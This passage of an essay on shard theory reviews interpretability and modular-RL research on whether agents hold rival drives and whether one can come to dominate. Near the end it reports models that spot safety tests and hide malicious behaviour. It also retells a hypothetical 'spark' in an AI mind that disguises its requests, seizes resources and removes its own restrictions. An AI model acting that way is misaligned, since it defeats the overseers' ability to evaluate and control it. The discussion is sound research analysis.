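Straight-line distance still affected the network's behaviour after the researchers controlled for path distance. This is odd for a planner, because a network that had worked out a thirty-step route to the cheese would have no obvious reason to behave differently when the cheese was just behind a wall. The network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks, like the baby whose heuristic only works on juice in front of it.

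The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They found that 11 channels tracked the cheese.

To check this, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

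Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network often sent the network to a different part of the maze while it ignored the real cheese. But this didn't work for every location, and it worked less well far from the path to the top right. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also help it seek cheese.

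In the most relevant experiments, researchers subtracted a "cheese vector" from the network's activations. This vector is the difference between its activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting the vector in 100 mazes made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding it had no effect.

The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with an altered version in which the reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make it less likely to. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector together, both effects appeared, which surprised them because they had expected the two changes to interfere with each other.

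The researchers could greatly weaken the pull of the cheese while leaving the pull of the corner in place, but they couldn't do the reverse. The corner's pull may be spread across the network, or it may just be a tendency to move up and to the right. Like disabling robot B's response to its battery, weakening one influence doesn't show whether the other is independent.

Even the cheese result is ambiguous. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese at that location, so the edit may have hidden the cheese rather than weakened a drive toward it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a network that also used the cheese for another purpose, such as a landmark to navigate by, and could then check whether it still did so after the edit.

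These experiments also do not show whether the network plans. It could solve mazes by searching for a route or by using learned rules to recognise promising corridors.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence of planning. It studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

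The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers didn't give it an explicit world model or a search procedure, but it does three rounds of internal computation before each move. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent's activations contained information about its future moves that simple classifiers couldn't get from the board alone.

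When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the agent started with an obvious route that wouldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate as it waited. They also tested copies of the agent saved at different points in training. Copies whose plans were easier for probes to read tended to solve more extra puzzles when given time to wait.

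The researchers then edited the agent's plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | With random edit | Agent pushes box along long route | With random edit |
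|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's own route worked very well in every layer. The box edits were less reliable, especially in the first layer, but always worked more often than random ones. Together with the probe results, this is strong evidence that the agent makes plans and acts on them.

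However, the agent's only task is to get boxes onto targets. Its plans for different boxes may compete for the same target, but they all serve that task. The experiments don't show that the planner would work for an unrelated goal, and the concepts the researchers found in it are about where to walk and which way to push boxes. This fits Pope's doubt that planning separates cleanly from goals, though a planner that only needed to move boxes might look like this even if planning could be more general elsewhere.

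Neither network, therefore, has been shown to have several drives using one planner. The maze network has two apparent influences but no demonstrated planner. Researchers have found a planner in the Sokoban agent, but they have not demonstrated a second drive that could use it. They could next train a Sokoban agent that also has to visit a charging square every so often. They could then read its plans with probes, try to remove the drives toward boxes and charging separately, and check whether the same circuits plan both kinds of trip.

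Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. That agent might be a good one to search for two drives, since the standard game has food to collect and ghosts to avoid. The researchers say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Language models that must choose between values

Researchers can give a language model requests that pit one value against another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) did this with more than 300,000 scenarios and twelve leading models to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

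One study found that different families of models systematically prioritize different values, even when their developers had trained them toward similar objectives. This suggests that the models have character traits nobody specified. In scenarios where the models disagreed most, they violated specifications at 5 to 13 times the usual rate.

These are differences between models, and two models can differ without a conflict inside either. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad poem, and a model can reply bluntly or gently. The scores in this example are invented.

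| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Total if honesty counts for 70% | Total if honesty counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Gentle | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Two models can respond differently even though each uses a single valuation. For example, a model that gives honesty 70% of the weight will be blunt, while one that gives it 30% will be gentle.

Some of the inconsistency also comes from the specifications. The study found principles that contradict each other, wording open to different interpretations, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a good response from a better one. A model might treat two similar requests differently because its instructions were vague.

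Value-conflict tests don't remove anything from a model or trace how it reached its answer, so they can't provide either half of the evidence for rival drives. They are useful for finding situations in which a model's internals are worth examining. If a model's answer changes when a scenario gives slightly more weight to kindness, researchers could look for whatever in the network responds to kindness and try to suppress it.

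### A workspace that many circuits use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) is more directly relevant to whether networks contain a shared planner. Its central idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and information becomes available for deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many other processes can read.

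They look for something similar in language models, which process text through a series of layers. Each layer reads from and writes to a shared vector of numbers. The researchers wanted to know which contents of that vector a model was ready to put into words, even if it wasn't about to say them. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

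where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and text position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The researchers averaged it over many positions in a thousand prompts, so that it captured what the model tends to say in general and not what one prompt made it say. They then converted the result into a ranked list of words.

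For example, when a model counted to five after being told to also introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers call the part of the model's internal space that holds such concepts the J-space.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the work, written after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. Some of those discussions led to new findings. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and the question of rival drives doesn't depend on the answer.

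With its J-space suppressed, a model can still produce fluent text and make many automatic inferences, but it does poorly at more complex internal reasoning. Vectors in this space also interact with the model's weights more broadly than other vectors do. The researchers think the space serves as a common format that many circuits read and write.

If so, many parts of the model rely on one shared resource for reasoning. This makes a shared planner more plausible, because a drive without its own reasoning circuits could still influence reasoning by putting a concept into the J-space. The J-space resembles Ruthenis's shared channel, but it carries concepts, not just activation strengths.

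But two drives could share a format without sharing a planner, just as departments of a company can use the same whiteboard while each makes its own plans. To show that two drives shared a planner, researchers would need to trace both to the same process for comparing courses of action, as well as to the same space for representing concepts. The researchers saw some competition for access to the J-space, but it was between concepts, such as "halfway" and "consciousness", which isn't necessarily competition between drives.

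In the same paper, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and concepts such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed those concepts, most of the improvement disappeared.

This looks like a removable influence on a language model's behaviour. The researchers knew its source because they had trained it in, and it worked through the space the model uses for reasoning. To establish that the model has rival drives, they would need a second influence that pushed the other way, such as a tendency to flatter the user, and would have to show that they could remove it while the ethical influence kept working.

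Another result hints at such a conflict. During safety evaluations, models sometimes represented words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because they recognised that they were being tested. Removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. One explanation is that recognising the test activated a drive to behave well, which had been outcompeting another drive.

A single valuation explains this equally well, though. If a model expects bad behaviour to go badly for it during a test, it will give that behaviour a low score whenever it thinks it is being tested. Removing that recognition would raise the score by changing the model's belief about its situation, without removing any drive.

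## How different rules settle a conflict between drives

Since the 1990s, some researchers have built rival drives into a single agent by dividing it into several learners, each with its own reward, and letting an arbitration rule choose the action. Most of these agents have no general planner, so they are simpler than the agents shard theorists have in mind. But researchers don't have to search for the drives, and they can keep them fixed while changing only the rule, which nobody can yet do with drives that a network has learned for itself.

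Each drive usually learns Q-values. $Q_i(x,a)$ is drive $i$'s estimate of the total reward, by its own measure, that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

### Four rules and three routes

Suppose the delivery robot is at the depot with a parcel. It can go straight to the door, go to the dock for a full recharge, or detour past the dock for a short top-up on the way to the door. The values below are invented.

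| Option | Delivery drive | Battery drive | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Dock | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Detour | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 |

Under the adding rule, which picks the action with the highest total, the robot takes the detour.

Under the strongest-bid rule, each drive bids only on the action with its highest Q-value, and the bid equals that Q-value. The delivery drive bids 10 for the direct route and the battery drive bids 6 for the dock, so the robot goes straight to the door.

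Under the largest-loss rule, the agent obeys the drive that would lose most if the agent obeyed another. The delivery drive would lose 10 if the robot went to the dock, while the battery drive would lose only 6 if the robot took the direct route, so the robot again goes straight to the door.

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, compares each action with what would happen if the drives reached no agreement. If that outcome is worth $d_i$ to drive $i$, the rule picks

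$$\arg\max_a \prod_i \big(Q_i(x,a) - d_i\big)$$

from the actions that leave no drive worse off than no agreement would. Suppose the robot just stands at the depot when there is no agreement, which is worth 0 to both drives. The detour wins with a product of 28, because the other two options each leave one drive with nothing.

The strongest-bid and largest-loss rules select a drive and then take the action that drive values most. They can't select the detour, because neither drive ranks it first. Even if the detour were worth 9.9 to the delivery drive and 5.9 to the battery drive, the robot would still go straight to the door. Adding and Nash bargaining select among the actions directly, so they can find a compromise.

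They also need more information, since every drive has to supply a value for every action. Ruthenis's shared channel carries only one activation strength per drive, which is enough to identify the strongest drive but not to show that the detour would satisfy both fairly well.

### Learning which drive has most to lose

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, worked out how drives could apply the largest-loss rule without any information about each other's aims. Each drive has a weight $W_i(x)$ for each situation, and the agent obeys the drive with the highest weight. Every drive that the agent didn't obey then updates its weight:

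$$W_i(x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,W_i(x) + \alpha\Big[Q_i(x,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the action the drive preferred, $r_i$ is the reward it received, $y$ is the situation the agent ended up in, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The square brackets contain the drive's loss, which is the value it predicted for taking $a_i$ minus the value of what happened instead.

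Suppose both of the robot's drives start with a weight of 0, $\alpha$ is one half, and the battery drive happens to lead. The robot goes to the dock, the delivery drive loses 10, and its weight rises to 5. The delivery drive now leads, so the robot takes the direct route, and the battery drive loses 6 each time. The battery drive's weight rises to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and it regains the lead. The delivery drive loses another 10, which raises its weight to 7.5. It then keeps the lead, because the battery drive's weight can approach 6 but never pass it.

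The winning drive's weight has to stay fixed. A drive loses nothing when the agent obeys it, so if the winner's weight kept updating, it would fall until another drive's weight exceeded it, and control would never stop switching between drives. Humphrys sketches a proof that the process settles in a finite world, and suggests that we can see the result as fair, since the likely winner is the drive that would otherwise lose the most.

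In the robot's case, the largest-loss rule agrees with the strongest-bid rule only because each drive gets nothing when the other wins. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where the rules disagree. Drive A values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and drive B values them at 0 and 0.9. A has the strongest bid, so under that rule the agent takes the first action and the drives get a total of 1.1. But A would lose only 0.1 if the agent took the second action, while B would lose 0.9 if it took the first. The largest-loss rule picks the second action, and the drives get a total of 1.9.

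Humphrys tested several rules on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, stay out of the family's way and return to its plug. The robot earned points towards an overall score, for example 5 for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
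| W-learning, each drive sees only what concerns it | 13.4 |
| Trained switch that selects a drive | 13.6 |
| W-learning, each drive's weight depends on the full situation | 14.9 |
| Strongest bid | 15.3 |
| Largest loss, calculated directly | 18.2 |

In the best version, all the drives chose among the same nine moves, so each could look up how much it would lose from the current leader's move instead of having to learn it. If another drive's loss was bigger than the leader's, that drive took over, and the process repeated until no drive had a bigger loss. This took 2.3 rounds on average.

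The strongest-bid rule also did well, beating both forms of W-learning. Humphrys thinks this is because the house offered few cases like A and B. Most drives just moved toward or away from something, and two moves that were about equally good for one drive usually went in similar directions, so they were about equally good for the other drives too. W-learning with restricted vision was further handicapped because the fire drive couldn't see dirt, so it had to use the same weight whether or not the dirt drive favored the same direction.

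The single learner's low score isn't strong evidence against having one valuation, because that learner had to learn about roughly 1.2 million situations, while the individual drives mostly used small lookup tables. Humphrys also didn't test adding, so the table leaves out the most obvious way to reach a compromise.

### Drives without a common unit

Now suppose the battery drive's values are multiplied by five, so that it assigns 30 to the dock and 20 to the detour. Its ranking of the routes stays the same, and the robot would behave as before if this drive alone controlled it.

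| Rule | Original values | Battery values multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Detour | Dock |
| Strongest bid | Direct route | Dock |
| Largest loss | Direct route | Dock |
| Nash bargaining | Detour | Detour |

If we multiply the battery values by $c$, adding gives totals of 10 for the direct route, $6c$ for the dock and $7+4c$ for the detour. The robot therefore takes the direct route when $c$ is below 0.75, takes the detour when $c$ is between 0.75 and 3.5, and goes to the dock when $c$ is above 3.5. The strongest-bid and largest-loss rules switch from the direct route to the dock when $c$ is about 1.67. Under Nash bargaining, the choice never changes, because multiplying one drive's values multiplies every product by the same number.

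This matters because learned drives have no obvious common unit. In *Value Formation*, the heuristic with strengths of 0 to 10 always loses to the one with strengths of 30 to 500. If we treat these numbers as values for plans, that is true only under the strongest-bid rule. Suppose the weaker drive values two plans at 10 and 0, and the stronger drive values them at 30 and 35. The second plan gets the strongest bid, 35, but the first has the higher total, 40 against 35. The weaker drive would also lose 10 if the second plan were chosen, while the stronger would lose only 5 if the first were chosen.

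A high starting level gives a drive an advantage only under the strongest-bid rule. The adding rule and the largest-loss rule depend on how much a drive's values differ between plans, so a drive whose values can differ by 470 will still usually overrule one whose values can differ by 10.

Nash bargaining avoids both problems, but its result depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose the robot would wander around until its battery died, an outcome worth 0 to the delivery drive and −20 to the battery drive. The direct route now scores 10 × 20 = 200 and the detour scores 7 × 24 = 168, so the robot takes the direct route. The battery drive does worse because it would lose more without an agreement. A designer can specify this fallback, but it isn't clear what would serve as one in a trained network, and the same is true of the vetoes that drives might trade.

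Tuning can also give drives comparable units. For the rules that didn't use the overall score directly, Humphrys searched for the reward sizes that gave the house robot the highest score, and found that the best sizes depended on the rule. The reward for reaching the plug was 0.41 in the best strongest-bid system, but 0.01 in all three of the best largest-loss systems.

Ordinary training could also do this tuning but, as with bargains, only for conflicts that occur during training. If a robot's battery never fell below 30% in training, its charging drive hasn't been tested for whether it has the right strength at 5% relative to the delivery drive.

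### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that no arbitration rule can have every property a designer would want. They treated the drives as voters and the agent's action as the result of an election, then applied a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the five properties:

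- The rule works for any possible set of drives.
- If every drive prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- The choice between two actions doesn't depend on a third.
- Multiplying one drive's values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- No drive always gets its way.

No rule has all five properties when there are at least three actions, so this limit applies to the robot's choice among three routes. The addition, strongest-bid and largest-loss rules all fail when the battery values are multiplied by five. Nash bargaining passes that test, but its choice between the detour and the direct route depends on a third outcome, the one that follows if there is no agreement.

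The theorem still allows an agent with several drives to behave well, because the agent's rule only has to work for the drives it has, not for every possible set. Simpkins and Isbell care about multiplication because they want programmers to be able to combine drives that different people wrote separately. Drives that developed together in one network may need this protection less, at least in familiar situations.

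Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed dropping the ban on dictators and letting an arbitrator make the final decision, with its own reward representing the good of the whole agent. Simpkins and Isbell built an arbitrator called Arbi-Q, which learns which drive to follow in each situation without using the sizes of the drives' values.

Researchers tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit in a five-by-five grid, with one drive to find food and another to avoid a wolf. The rabbit scored 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step in which it avoided the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. When the wolf drive's rewards were multiplied by 10, an agent that added its drives' values settled at a lower score than before, but Arbi-Q's performance didn't drop.

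Arbi-Q had an advantage because its arbitrator learned from the same score that the researchers used to judge the agents. Someone also had to decide how much food was worth relative to safety and write that into the score, so the problem of comparing drives shifted to the design of the score. Because Arbi-Q always follows a single drive, it could never send the delivery robot on the detour.

### Values that assume full control

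Adding the drives' values can fail even when they use the same units, because of how each drive learns its values. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that adding leads to worse behaviour overall when each drive uses Q-learning, a standard method. Q-learning bases the value of an action on the best action that could follow it. For each drive, that is the best action by its own measure, even though another drive may determine what the agent does next.

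*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that such an agent may wait forever. To adapt the paper's example to the delivery robot, suppose the detour is closed, either errand ends the robot's shift, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route has a total value of 10 and the dock has 6. Waiting one step appears to be worth 9 to the delivery drive, whose estimate assumes the robot will take the direct route next, and 5.4 to the battery drive, whose estimate assumes the robot will go to the dock next. The total for waiting is 14.4, which is more than 10, so the robot waits. The numbers are the same on the next step, so it waits again.

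Each estimate would be correct if that drive controlled the robot, but the sum includes two futures that can't both happen. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. But the donkey's options are equally good, while the robot would do better to deliver the parcel. Adding some randomness to the robot's choices wouldn't solve the problem.

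Russell and Zimdars fix this by having each drive use Sarsa, a method that bases an action's value on what the agent actually does next. If the robot keeps waiting, each new estimate for waiting is 0.9 times the last. The total falls from 14.4 to 13.0, 11.7, 10.5 and then 9.4, at which point the robot sets off for the door. Russell and Zimdars found that with Sarsa the agent learns the best policy for the sum of the drives' rewards.

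Laroche and colleagues saw the same failure in a game like Pac-Man, with a separate learner for each place where fruit could appear. When each learner assumed it had full control and $\gamma$ was 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.4 made the player almost perfect, but it did badly when the researchers added noise to the rewards. Learners that instead predicted what the whole agent would do played almost perfectly with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and coped better with noise.

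This remedy is guaranteed to work only if every learner observes the full situation. A fruit learner that observes only the player and its own fruit lacks some of the information needed to predict what the others will make the agent do. The charging drive would have a similar problem if it responded only to the battery.

Like Q-learning, W-learning uses the term $\max_b Q_i(y,b)$, which assumes that a drive will control the next step even if it has just lost. The W-learning formula therefore understates the loss when the agent overrules that drive many times in a row.

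Drives that develop through reinforcement may avoid this mistake at first, because they learn from what the whole agent did. A shared planner could reintroduce it. If the charging drive gives the planner "robot at the dock" as a target, the planner returns a route that works only if that target remains set until the robot arrives. The drive's bid for that route will be too high if the delivery drive is likely to take over halfway.

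### Four needs and one body

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent does better with separate drives or with a single learner. The agent lived in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource, much as an animal has levels of water and blood sugar. The levels started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell by 0.004 with every step. The agent could raise one level by staying near the right resource, but the other three fell while it stayed there.

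The single learner earned reward for reducing a combined measure of how far all four levels were from their targets. The modular agent had four learners, each rewarded for one level only, and it added their Q-values to choose a move. Both agents received the same information and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. Each learned over one life of 30,000 steps.

The single learner needed a long period of random moves at the start to perform well. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single learners after only one random step. The researchers suggest that each drive's actions provide exploration for the others. When the agent goes to get water, for example, its hunger drive learns about a place that hunger would not have led the agent to visit.

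Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three levels stable, while the single learner's were disrupted and didn't clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the formula for the single learner's reward, which was the reduction in

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i |5-h_i|^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the level of resource $i$. Suppose three levels are each 1 away from the target and the fourth is on target. Correcting one of the three reduces $D$ by about 0.32. If the fourth level is stuck at 20 and remains in the formula, the same correction reduces $D$ by only about 0.002. The single learner would then get almost no reward for looking after its other needs, while each module's reward would be unaffected. A different way of combining the needs might have made the single learner much more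 robust.

The experiment also avoided the problem of scale, because all four needs had the same target, starting level and reward formula. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which suited the single learner best but also limits the error that comes from each drive learning as if it had full control. They built the drives in from the start, and neither agent had a planner.

A later journal article on the project, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and still did well as the number of needs grew. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the modules as competing when the agent selects an action. In the 2022 experiment, however, the agent only added up the modules' values, so no single module ever controlled it.

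Dulberg and colleagues suggest replacing the plain sum with another learner that adjusts the weight of each drive as conditions change. Like Arbi-Q, this method could correct for a drive whose values were too large. But it would still choose among actions, so it could also find a compromise that no drive would have proposed.

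## Whether one drive can come to dominate

When an agent's drives merge into a lopsided compromise, the result can look as if one drive had taken over. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds might choose mostly dogs in either case. One can tell the two apart by offering more of what the weaker drive wants. If the compromise gives dogs 80% of the weight and diamonds 20%, the agent will trade one dog for any offer of more than four diamonds. If its dog drive has taken over, it won't trade a dog even for a million diamonds, unless it can sell the diamonds to buy more dogs.

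One of the nine theses in Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory is that the more agentic drives will end up in control. He calls a drive agentic if it has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context. Chan's own view is weaker. He expects an agent's drives to become more goal-directed on the whole as the agent becomes more coherent, but he is undecided about whether this would involve some drives taking control from others or drives merging and reconciling.

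### Starving a rival

In Chan's example, a drive to be healthy steers a person away from a sweet shop, so the craving for sweets never becomes active. A drive to work might similarly steer a person away from video games. Reinforcement strengthens only computations that run, so a drive that stays inactive is not strengthened, while the agentic drive continues to be reinforced.

The health drive can weaken the craving as a side effect, just by predicting that walking past the shop leads to eating sweets. Steven Byrnes describes an extreme human case. He has avoided cocaine all his life because he knows he would get addicted and doesn't want to be, so his existing drives have kept a rival drive for cocaine from forming.

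How far an avoided drive weakens depends on whether unused drives fade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drive's strength $s$ changes after each training episode according to

$$s_{t+1} = 0.95\,s_t + 0.1\,p$$

where $p$ is the chance that the drive's context occurs in an episode. The strength settles where the 5% loss equals the gain, which is at $s = 2p$. If the context occurs in half of all episodes, the drive settles at a strength of 1. If an agentic rival cuts that chance to 0.1, the drive eventually settles at 0.2. Getting there takes a while, because after $n$ episodes the strength is

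$$s_n = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95^n$$

which is about 0.49 after 20 episodes and 0.24 after 60.

The craving recovers as fast as it fades. If the sweet shop opens a branch beside the office and the chance goes back to 0.5, the craving climbs from 0.2 to about 0.71 in 20 episodes. So the health drive has to keep up the avoidance indefinitely. Even a strength of 0.2 may be enough for the craving to win when it becomes active, especially if the two drives bid on different scales.

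Without the 5% loss, avoidance wouldn't weaken the craving, which would return at its old strength when its context did. Some training methods cause a similar loss. Weight decay, for example, slightly shrinks a network's connections at every step, so circuits that are no longer reinforced fade. Chan thinks such methods probably speed up the takeover.

He also has a toy model in which the rival loses influence without fading. Each drive outputs a number, and the agent follows the rival with probability

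$$P(\text{rival}) = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{a}}$$

where $r$ is the rival's number and $a$ is the agentic drive's. If both are 1, the agent follows the rival half the time. If reinforcement raises $a$ to 5 while $r$ stays at 1, the agent follows the rival less than 2% of the time. But this requires both drives to be active at once. Chan's definition of an agentic drive guarantees that, since such a drive operates in every context. A drive to work that switched off at weekends would leave the weekends to video games.

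A starved drive's goal can still be met. The delivery robot's delivery drive, for example, could keep its charging drive inactive by visiting the dock early and often, so that the battery never ran low. The charging drive would fade, but the battery would stay charged. On ordinary days nobody could tell that the delivery drive had taken over. As with the wrapper-mind, the takeover would become visible only if the depot closed for good.

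To starve a rival, a drive also needs some control over which situations the model encounters. Developers mostly choose a language model's training tasks, and a drive inside the model can't stop it from being given maths problems, for example. The drive has more control within a long task, where the model's early choices affect what it encounters later, and would have still more in a system that kept learning after release.

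A drive might also influence reinforcement without changing the situation. Alex Turner tries to influence his own reinforcement this way. When a friend compliments his writing, his default thought is that it feels good because the friend complimented him, and he expects this thought to make him more inclined to seek approval. He instead concentrates on the careful thinking that led to the work, hoping to reinforce that thinking. He calls this a hunch and says he has no tight argument for it. If it works, a drive that habitually came to mind whenever reward arrived could be reinforced for results that other drives produced.

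### Interfering with reflection

When a planner merges an agent's drives, a drive that can interfere with the merging gains an "asymmetric advantage" over those that can't, according to *Value Formation*. Thane Ruthenis gives the examples of a spiritualist who refuses any change of world view that leaves out spirits, and a person who rejects any line of thought that ends with having to hate their friends. Ruthenis thinks deontologists come about when people stop the merging at some point and accept that their decisions won't be fully consistent. A habit of folding blankets, by contrast, probably doesn't interfere with reflection, so it has little influence on the result.

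A drive can prevail by interfering with the planner, even when the bids favour another plan. In the earlier example, the baby had three plans, and carrying the juice pouch to the adult had the highest total bid, at 8 points. If the juice drive could keep the planner from generating that plan, drinking the juice now would win by 6 points to 5, though neither drive had changed its bids. In an everyday decision, the juice drive would gain one drink this way, but the same interference during reflection could affect what the agent pursues from then on.

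However, a drive doesn't remove the others just by protecting its own place in the merged goal. Suppose the robot's charging drive keeps the planner from concluding that charge is only a means of travel. The planner then can't treat charging as just part of the goal of being able to travel, so charging survives as a separate goal, and the delivery goal survives too. To dominate, the charging drive would also have to keep the planner from working out what the delivery drive aims at, and it is hard to see why training would have rewarded that.

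Ruthenis also points out that people can change their behaviour almost overnight because of an argument. Someone who has donated to their local community since childhood might stop after learning about utilitarianism. A week-old utilitarian drive should lose any contest of strength with a lifelong habit, so Ruthenis infers that deliberation can bypass bidding. The planner may itself be a bloc of advanced drives that specialise in making plans, in which case a planner that overruled the other drives would be an example of some drives taking over. But ordinary bidding might also explain the charity case. An older and stronger drive, such as a wish to help people, may have backed the change because of the argument and outbid the habit of giving locally.

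During reflection, a weak drive can also prevail over a strong one on matters to which the strong one is indifferent. Ruthenis imagines an AI system with a strong concern for humans that doesn't cover torn-off thumbs, and a weaker, sadistic drive to tear them off. A planner trying to satisfy both would permit tearing off thumbs. Ruthenis admits that the example isn't realistic. Turner, who doubts that drives lose control to the planner at all, had asked why a concern for humans would ever bid for plans in which people die. The two disagree about whether drives can still bid effectively while the planner is merging them. If they can, the concern for humans could bid against a plan as soon as the system foresaw a result that the concern covers, but it still wouldn't bid against tearing off thumbs.

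A drive must also have learned how to interfere. Human drives keep learning, so they can develop new defences as the planner develops new concepts. Drives in a network with frozen weights can't, and *Value Formation* suggests that this may make them less capable of conflict and negotiation. They could interfere only in ways that earned reward in training, when the network may have done little reflection.

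### Recruiting the rest of the mind

The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen imagines a mind that could achieve many difficult goals but doesn't push strongly for any outcome. He compares it to a forest full of dry wood. The spark is a part of the mind that starts to act strategically, choosing whatever actions it predicts will move the long-term future toward one outcome. It recruits the abilities around it to serve its own goal, and each ability it recruits makes the next easier to recruit.

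In Benson-Tilsen's story, which he says isn't supposed to be realistic, the spark begins with hardly any knowledge of its surroundings. It uses a programming module to find out what other modules exist, and a module for playing with things to experiment on them. It learns to disguise its requests as coming from elsewhere. By searching the mind's logs, it discovers that other modules have solved their shortages of memory and computing power by asking an index for help, so it does the same. Eventually it removes its own restrictions.

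A planner that accepts any target would let one drive become dominant very quickly, because a drive that gained sole access to it would immediately have all the planner's abilities.

The argument depends on the rest of the mind not resisting, on the grounds that resistance would be a strong push and this mind has none. A commenter suspected a fallacy here, since a mind can lack strong goals as a whole while some of its parts have them. For example, the delivery robot stands still at the depot when each drive blocks the other's trip. From outside, it appears to have no strong goal, but two strong drives would oppose any spark that began to use its planner for a third purpose.

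Benson-Tilsen thought this was a good point, but he believed he could repair his argument by adding the premise that a mind's abilities come in separable parts. In a mind that was "an obscure mess where nothing is factored", a newcomer couldn't use one ability without going through the whole mind. He thinks minds strongly tend to become more separable. The Sokoban agent's box-pushing planner is slight evidence against his view, since an unrelated drive might have little use for it. But a system with many tasks would benefit more from general planning.

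A mind that tries to defend itself would have to know a lot about takeovers to notice and block every sneaky way of taking over, and a spark could use that knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also suggests, as a possible defence, that selection for creativity might favour minds that stay open to new ideas, and that such minds might have to keep any one part from taking over.

Another commenter proposed real cases: office politics spreading through a charity, a computer virus moving through a network, and an aimless student who adopts an ambitious ideology such as effective altruism or communism. Benson-Tilsen didn't think the student usually qualified, because most people who join the effective altruism movement pursue its aims in a fairly narrow set of ways. In the commenter's experience, converts start to optimise many more parts of their lives. Even on the commenter's account, the student's other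 drives survive, since converts still get hungry, fall in love and want their friends to like them.

For the wildfire argument to work, the spark (the first goal-directed part) must also be strategic from the beginning, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't explain where such a part would come from. A juice drive that only repeats what has worked before wouldn't explore other modules. The argument starts after that part has appeared, so it has the same gap that Richard Ngo criticized in shard theory.

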